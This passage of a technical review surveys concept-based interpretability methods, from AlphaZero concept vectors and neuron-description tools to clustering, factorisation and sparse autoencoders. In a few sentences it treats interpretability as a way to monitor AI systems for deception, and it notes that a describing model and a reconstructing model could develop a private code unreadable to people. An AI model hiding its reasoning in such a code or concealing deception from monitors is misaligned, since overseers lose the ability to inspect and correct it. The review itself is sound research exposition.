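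Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the team added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. This leaves fewer possible vectors and makes it less likely that *v* mixes several concepts. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also left out pairs that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

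To favour advanced concepts, they started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

### Teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the team collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the chosen line also satisfies the inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

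For the concepts shown, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also outperformed students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. Prototypes may be good teaching material in general, so the faster learning is only partly evidence of one specific concept.

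The second filter selects for novelty. The team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct its vector more accurately than an equal number of human ones, however many of each they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

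To support the idea that there is something new to find, the researchers counted the independent directions in each set of games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 dimensions and human games span 7,857. The difference is real but fairly small, and it could reflect unusual positions as well as unusual ideas. The novelty filter has a similar weakness, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage. The filter counts an idea as new if it is poorly represented in grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster may still know it.

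### Four grandmasters

The final test was on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles made from the prototypes, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
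|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small. The concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.32. Counting only the direction of change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Each grandmaster also had a different set of concepts, so the evidence for any one concept is a single person's answers to about eight puzzles.

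A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who were shown AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although it did compare the student networks with ones trained on random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The team acknowledges this but thinks players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely search for hidden ideas. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The results make it plausible that people can learn from such vectors, but don't establish that these grandmasters learned the particular concepts.

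### Concepts without a word

One concept, on which a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, shows how hard the results are to put into words. In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, let a pawn chase it away, and retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. In another puzzle for the same concept, White repositions the queen and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king.

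The team says the concept in these examples seems to involve using tactical themes against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a great deal of strong chess, and the team acknowledges that it may not be clear what makes the examples a distinct concept. They also linked the vector to known concepts in a graph, where it was connected to "space" and "recapture", but this describes an unfamiliar idea only in terms of familiar ones.

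Alignment researchers face a related problem when they try to find out what a system knows that its supervisors don't. AlphaZero is an encouraging case because some of TCAV's developers extended concept vectors to a system much stronger than its users and obtained something that experts could study. But chess is an unusually easy case, because a player can benefit from a good move without being able to name the idea behind it, and an engine can check the move. Someone looking for deception needs to know what a direction represents to tell whether its activity is a reason for concern. Schut and colleagues used puzzles to convey concepts without a shared language, and their method does not produce written descriptions of them.

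## From fixed labels to written descriptions of neurons

Network dissection can only give a unit a label that is in the dataset, so a unit that detects anything else gets the closest available label or none. From 2020 on, researchers tried to lift this limit, first by combining existing labels and later by having a model write a description in ordinary language.

### Combining labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept network dissection's masks, its 0.5% threshold and its IoU score, but allowed a label to be a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in their scene classifier matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Six made-up pixels show how such a formula can beat a single label:

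| Pixel | Unit active | Water | River | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy river | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grey lake | yes | yes | no | no |
| Green pond | yes | yes | no | no |
| Blue lake | no | yes | no | yes |
| Blue river | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blue sky | no | no | no | yes |

"Water" shares two pixels with the unit's mask, and together they cover four, so the IoU is 0.5. "Water OR river" shares three pixels with the mask, and together they cover five, which gives 0.6. Adding "AND NOT blue" removes the two pixels outside the mask and raises the IoU to 1.

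A formula can combine up to ten of 1,105 concepts, which allows too many combinations to try them all. Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with one more concept, and again keeps the ten best. This search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) aims to guarantee finding it by separating the contributions to the IoU from places with one concept and places with several.

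In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. As with Net2Vec, some gain is expected because the search also includes the simpler option, here single labels. The formulas themselves are more informative than the gain in IoU. Network dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-part formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and the other 31% were polysemantic.

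They also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Some units had learned crude shortcuts, such as one that favoured "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula described a unit, the less accurate this network was when the unit was active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the scene classifier the correlation was +0.31. An easily described unit may therefore be a sign that the network has learned a bad rule.

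The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not checking whether their explanations are grounded in the model. That is a little harsh, since they used the formulas to choose words and image patches that changed the networks' predictions in predictable ways.

A more practical weakness is that a formula can match a unit accurately without explaining what it detects. One unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas recognised it as a detector of vertical rails, but Broden has no label for those, so a person had to supply the description.

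### Sentences instead of labels

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a model to describe individual units in words. Their method, MILAN, represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. Three people described what these regions had in common for each of 20,000 units in seven networks, and the team trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions.

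The most probable caption is often a general phrase that would suit many units. MILAN therefore looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

where *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would describe the unit's images *E* this way, *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit, and λ is 0.2. Suppose "animals" has probabilities of 0.10 for these images and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.06 and 0.001. The first phrase scores −1.70 and the second −1.43, so MILAN picks the more specific one even though the captioning model alone would prefer "animals".

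The team tested MILAN on networks it had not been trained on and compared its descriptions with those written by people, using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, network dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional explanations 0.01 to 0.03. The low scores for compositional explanations probably reflect format as much as accuracy, since a string of labels and operators does not resemble a sentence. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving out the cupcakes for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

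BERTScore measures how closely MILAN's descriptions match those of people who saw the same kind of top images, so it cannot detect when both are wrong in the same way about what else the unit does. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes units without using human descriptions or labeled pictures. It uses CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture in a collection. The method then records a unit's average activation on each picture and chooses the word that best fits the pictures that activate the unit strongly.

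To check the results, Oikarinen and Weng labelled units in a network's final layer, where the correct label is the name of the class. On 267 scene classes whose names are in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% and network dissection for 44%. This test is more objective than comparing descriptions, but it is easy because training forces each final-layer unit to match a named class, while a hidden unit may not match any word. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's description was a good match for 65.5%.

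### GPT-4 as author and judge

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to text. The team, which worked at OpenAI, used GPT-4 both to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to score the descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls this the seminal approach to labelling neurons in language models. It works as follows:

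1. GPT-4 receives text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token. Bills and colleagues call this *simulation*.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

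Suppose a neuron's activations on the tokens "the", "river", "Paris" and "London" are 0, 0, 8 and 4. GPT-4 explains the neuron as "references to Paris" and predicts activations of 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.87, although the explanation leaves out London.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons, and most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Huang and colleagues, who later tested the explanations, counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of all the neurons. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised an explanation after considering possible counterexamples, and when more capable models wrote the explanations. But GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models,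 which alignment researchers most want to understand.

### What the language model changed

The basic procedure is still that of network dissection. Researchers collect a unit's strong activations, propose a label, and score how well it matches.

| Method | Where the description comes from | What the score compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | A list of 1,197 labels | Labelled regions in images |
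| Compositional explanations | Formulas of up to ten labels | Labelled regions in images |
| MILAN | A model trained on human descriptions | Descriptions people wrote |
| CLIP-Dissect | A list of 20,000 words | Class names, for final-layer units |
| GPT-4 explanations | Anything GPT-4 can write | The neuron's activations, through GPT-4's predictions |

GPT-4 can write explanations without a fixed list of labels, so it can describe a neuron that responds to an unusual grammatical pattern or a figure of speech. But a low score is harder to interpret. Network dissection tries every label in the dataset on every unit, so a low IoU means that none of them fits well. A low score for a GPT-4 explanation may mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or only that GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation.

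The larger change is that the score is less independent. For Broden, people had labelled the lamps before anyone looked at the units. In OpenAI's method, the same model writes an explanation and then interprets it. If GPT-4 reads a vague phrase in the same unusual way both times, the explanation gets a high score even though a person would take it to mean something else. Bills and colleagues also had contractors write and score explanations, which provides some check on this but would be hard to extend to all 307,200 neurons.

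### One neuron, different meanings

All these methods rely on inputs that strongly activate a unit, and those inputs depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that this dependence can mislead researchers. The team, which included Martin Wattenberg, a co-creator of TCAV, studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers.

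Someone who looked at only one collection of text would have been confident in a wrong description of neuron 221. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated it were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random selection.

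| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same with images, but here the result is evidence against treating either as meaningful. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each one supplies a different cluster. The sample is small, but the comparison with random sentences makes it hard to argue that the annotators imagined the patterns. The patterns are real, but it is a mistake to treat them as the neuron's meaning.

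Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which a word's frequency steadily rose or fell in more than one dataset, so not every apparent concept is an illusion. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. OpenAI's neuron explanations have the same weakness in principle. OpenAI acknowledged that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation.

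### Stricter tests of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the explanation. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fitted the explanation.

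Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted its explanation. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Randomly matched explanations scored close to zero, so the real ones do contain information. But the test was stricter than OpenAI's claim required, because Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

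They also explained how a wrong description can get a perfect score. OpenAI calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

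1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 XL uses neurons in the way their explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, replacing larger and larger groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect.

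This result is a more serious problem for the explanations than the first, because it means they are a poor guide to which neurons to edit. It is also evidence against treating individual neurons as the thing to explain. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and even the well-chosen groups contained hundreds of neurons.

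Their last objection was to the use of ordinary language. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That would bring back some of the precision of Mu and Andreas's formulas, but people would need training to read the explanations.

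### Better scores and fuller descriptions

Later work has addressed many of these criticisms, beginning with the scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a unit that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, so raters who see only those pictures will give that label the top score. Across all six pictures, though, "animal" has an IoU of 3/6 = 0.5, while "pet" has an IoU of 1.

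The study then tested 18 scoring methods by deleting half of a concept's correct labels or adding wrong ones, either of which should lower the score. Only five methods passed, including ordinary correlation and IoU, network dissection's original score. IoU was therefore sounder than many of its successors. Correlation failed when computed on a mixture of top and random excerpts, as OpenAI had used it, so the problem was the choice of excerpts.

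Paying people to score a description on all kinds of inputs is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, cut the cost about thirtyfold by choosing the most informative inputs to show raters. According to the supplement to a later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), using three raters and 180 inputs costs about $2.20 per explanation, with an expected error of 20–25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, checking one explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

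Automatic scoring will therefore remain necessary, and it needs harder examples. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that random text is a weak test of whether a description is too broad. If a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", a random excerpt will rarely contain "stop" in any other context. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) creates new inputs from a proposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds to them.

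Other researchers have tried to make the descriptions more complete. OpenAI had noted that its explanations covered only what activates a neuron. A neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. *Circuit Insights* (2025) combines the tokens that activate a neuron with those it makes more or less likely in the output. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts to have a language model describe the texts that activate a neuron and the continuations it promotes or suppresses. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a language model to split the description of a polysemantic neuron into separate meanings. This is useful only if the original description mentions them all, which was also MILAN's difficulty with the dog faces and cupcakes.

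### Describing something other than neurons

A better description doesn't help if a neuron has no clear meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore automatically described the features of sparse autoencoders, and found them much more interpretable than neurons.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a whole activation vector at once in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their team at Anthropic included Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who had worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations. The team trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector *h* into text, and a second, shortened copy to turn the text back into a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the two vectors.

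As in OpenAI's method, a description is good if a model can recover the activations from it. But here the reconstruction score is used to train the describing model as well as to evaluate the finished text. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 0% for always guessing the average vector.

A high figure does not guarantee that the text is true or readable, since the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised departures from readable language. The descriptions still contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text, but usually get the general subject right. The team reads them mainly for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and uses other methods to check the conclusions.

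An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

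## Finding concepts without labels: clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders

TCAV starts from a concept someone has chosen, and neuron descriptions start from a network's individual units. From 2019 on, computer vision researchers tried to avoid both starting points by automatically clustering or decomposing a network's activations, treating the resulting directions as candidate concepts, and only then looking for names. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which alignment researchers took up in 2023 to study language models, work the same way.

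### Clustering pieces of pictures

To remove the need for hand-picked examples, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, developed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). Been Kim was one of the four authors. ACE explains one class of an image classifier at a time:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. This gives 7,250 segments.
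2. Resize each segment to fit the network's input and record its activation vector at a late layer.
3. Sort the vectors into 25 clusters with *k-means*, which assigns every vector to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept examples.

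Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception V3. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle mattered and the asphalt under it did not, as one would hope. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The team found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training pictures they inspected.

An auditor using TCAV would have had to think of testing for jerseys. ACE finds such cues without anyone specifying them first, but only if they form a patch of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be hard to extract.

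People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants looked at sets of six images, one of which came from a different concept, and picked out the odd one 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. ACE's score is high partly because step 4 had already removed the worst-fitting segments. Participants agreed less about what the clusters meant. On average, 56% described a cluster with the most common word for it or a synonym.

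The network also relied on these clusters to classify images. With only the five top-ranked concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy, and without them it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The arrangement of the concepts often mattered little. For 20 classes, the network still recognised over 80% of the images that the team made by scattering segments of the class's four most important concepts over a blank image.

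ACE sometimes returned several versions of what looks like one concept, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. Nobody knows whether the network distinguishes between them or whether k-means split one concept into several clusters.

### Do the concepts suffice?

Several concepts with high TCAV scores may together explain very little of a prediction. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures how well a network can predict using only a given set of concepts.

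They take the dot product of the activations with each concept direction and set low values to zero. A small additional network translates these concept scores back into activations, and the original network's later layers make a prediction from them. The *completeness* of the set is

η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the four concepts alone gave about 88.8%, since (0.888 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.97.

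Completeness can reveal concepts that TCAV misses. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, by computing *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*c*₁*c*₂. More of concept 1 raises the output when concept 2 is absent and lowers it when concept 2 is present. If both cases are equally common, concept 1 has a TCAV score of 0.5, like a random direction. Either concept alone has a completeness of 0, because it doesn't help predict the output without the other, but the two together have a completeness of 1.

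Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley value from game theory, which is a concept's average contribution to completeness over all orders of adding the concepts. Here concept 1 contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its share is 0.5. Concept 2 has the same share.

They also searched for directions that maximise completeness, with extra terms that keep the concepts distinct and each concept's best-matching patches similar. They tested this method on synthetic pictures containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People who looked at the best-matching patches identified all five shapes with this method and three with ACE. Only eight people rated each method, and the team designed the pictures itself.

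A set of concepts can be complete without being understandable. Enough arbitrary directions will preserve almost everything in a layer, and the additional network, with 500 hidden units, may combine the concept scores in ways the original network never does. Yeh and colleagues point out that if completeness is high but the concepts are incoherent, the network may rely on something people would struggle to explain.

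### From clusters to sums

K-means places every segment in exactly one cluster, so a patch of zebra on grass must count as either zebra or grass. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF represents each activation vector as a sum of concept directions with weights of zero or more, so the patch can be part stripes and part grass. *CRAFT* also replaced ACE's segments with random crops and averaged the activations over positions, so that grass counts as the same concept whether it is at the top or bottom of a picture.

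In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", and people shovelling snow in the training images often wear ski pants. A heat map highlighting the astronaut's legs would not have shown that the "ski pants" concept influenced the classification.

If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights for it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to split it into sub-concepts. Participants saw crops that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and they chose the sub-concept as the better fit about three quarters of the time.

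The team tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do with new pictures. A score of 1 means people who saw an explanation did no better than those who saw none.

| Task | Best heat-map method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two kinds of fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with huskies and wolves, where the task was to find a bias in the classifier. On leaves, its lead over heat maps was negligible. On foxes, where the task was to understand complicated mistakes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

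### One formula for all of them

These methods solve versions of one problem, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed. Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per picture and one column per unit. The methods look for two smaller tables, *U* and *V*, such that

*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are the concept directions, which together form a *dictionary*. Each row of *U* holds one picture's *codes*, which say how much of each direction to add up. For a single picture with activation vector *h*, the formula reads

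*h* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₖ*v*ₖ

All the methods minimise the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UV*ᵀ. They differ in what they allow the tables to contain:

| Method | Codes *U* | Dictionary *V* |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | One code per picture is 1, the rest are 0 | Any directions |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Any numbers | Perpendicular directions of length 1 |
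| NMF (CRAFT) | Zero or positive | Zero or positive entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | Output of a small network, with at most *K* codes that are not zero | Any directions |

Suppose a layer has two units, and a striped shirt has the activations (2, 1), a lawn (1, 2) and a zebra on grass (3, 3). With two clusters, k-means groups the shirt and the lawn around the centre (1.5, 1.5) and leaves the zebra on its own. This gives a squared error of 1, the lowest possible, but neither cluster isolates stripes or grass. NMF can use the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), which give the codes (1, 0) for the shirt, (0, 1) for the lawn and (1, 1) for the zebra, with no error.

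PCA reconstructs activations best for a given number of directions, but it can miss something present in every picture, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, because it finds the directions along which pictures differ most. Its reconstructions can also include negative activations for layers that never produce them.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are the figures for ResNet-50:

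| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of codes that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The last column measures how much the dictionary changes when you extract it from a different subset of the pictures. NMF is a reasonable compromise, with an error almost as low as PCA's and much more stable concepts. The comparison leaves out SAEs, although the formula covers them.

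A network does not necessarily use the concepts that reconstruct its activations well. Fel and colleagues give the example of photographs of St Bernards, where grass may account for much of the activations without helping the network recognise the dog. Researchers therefore have to measure each concept's importance separately, for example by computing TCAV's sensitivity with respect to each code *u*ᵢ.

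*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) confirms that the unsupervised methods differ only in their constraints, and extends this analysis to networks trained to predict through labelled concepts. These networks also use non-negative codes, so in both cases the concepts can describe only what can be formed by adding directions, not subtracting them.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

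In the vision methods, a dictionary for one class usually has fewer directions than the layer has units. Language models seem to need more directions than units because concepts outnumber units, the same reason Fong and Vedaldi had given for image classifiers. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a network could represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular, which is called *superposition*.

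Take two units and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart: *v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *v*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation vector is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. Reading each feature with a dot product gives:

| Features present | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
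| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only feature 1 is present, replacing negative readings with zero gives exactly the right answer. If two features are present, the same step recovers both at half their strength. If all three are present, they cancel and the information is lost.

The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in 0.7% of cases. Features also interfere much less in larger layers. The cosine between any two directions is −0.5 in this example, but random directions in a layer with hundreds of units are nearly perpendicular.

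Superposition would explain why single units are hard to describe. Unit 1 goes up with feature 1 and down with the other two, even though each feature has its own direction in the layer. Recovering the three directions requires an *overcomplete* dictionary, one with more entries than there are units. Such a dictionary can reconstruct the same activations from many different sets of codes, so there must also be a reason to prefer one set. SAEs are trained to produce codes that are mostly zero, on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time.

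### SPINE: a sparse autoencoder for word vectors

Language researchers had used both ideas years earlier. Word vectors such as those of Mikolov and colleagues are dense, meaning that every word has a nonzero value on all 300 or so dimensions, and single dimensions rarely mean anything. A 2015 method called sparse overcomplete word vectors used an overcomplete dictionary to rewrite them as codes whose entries were mostly zero. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) did this with a sparse autoencoder.

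An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. SPINE's has 300 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 300 outputs:

*z* = *f*(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

*x̃* = *zW*ₒ + *b*ₒ

Here *x* is the word vector, *z* holds the 1,000 codes, *x̃* is the reconstruction, and *f* clips values to between 0 and 1. The rows of *W*ₒ form the dictionary, so this is the same formula as before except for the constant *b*ₒ.

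Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus two penalties. The first applies when a hidden unit's average value over all words exceeds 0.15. This penalty alone does not make the codes sparse, because a unit could avoid it with a value of 0.15 for every word. The second penalty therefore sums *z*(1 − *z*) over all codes. This term is 0 when a code is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when the code is 0.5, so it pushes codes towards 0 or 1.

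Crowd workers then saw a dimension's top four words mixed with one that did not belong, and tried to identify it. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse vectors of 2015 | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards SPINE, because its settings were chosen using an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words go together. The 2015 method used settings that do well at judging word similarity.

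SPINE's dimensions often separated the senses of a word. For "remote", one covered villages and huts, another mountainous country, and a third buttons and keyboards. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the dimensions became even more coherent, but the vectors did much worse on tasks such as text classification. Subramanian and colleagues had to limit the reconstruction error so that the codes stayed useful as well as easy to read. Researchers later found the same trade-off in SAEs for language models.

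### Anthropic's sparse autoencoders

Unlike a word vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs, a language model's activations depend on the whole text so far, so they can represent what a passage is about or what is likely to come next. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activations of a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

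Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives a typical example of the problem the team wanted to solve, a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Towards monosemanticity* describes these features as linear combinations of neuron activations and as better units of analysis than neurons.

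A one-layer network can do very little, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others were active on errors in computer code, flattery or descriptions of deception. Artificially increasing a feature's activation changed the model's output in a way that matched what the feature represented.

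The features for deception were the most interesting to alignment research, but their existence is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. A model trained on novels and court reports needs some way to represent lying, whether or not it lies. The team also warned against reading too much into these features.

Roughly 65% of the largest SAE's 34 million features were never active in the sample used to check them, so the feature count also overstates what the SAE found.

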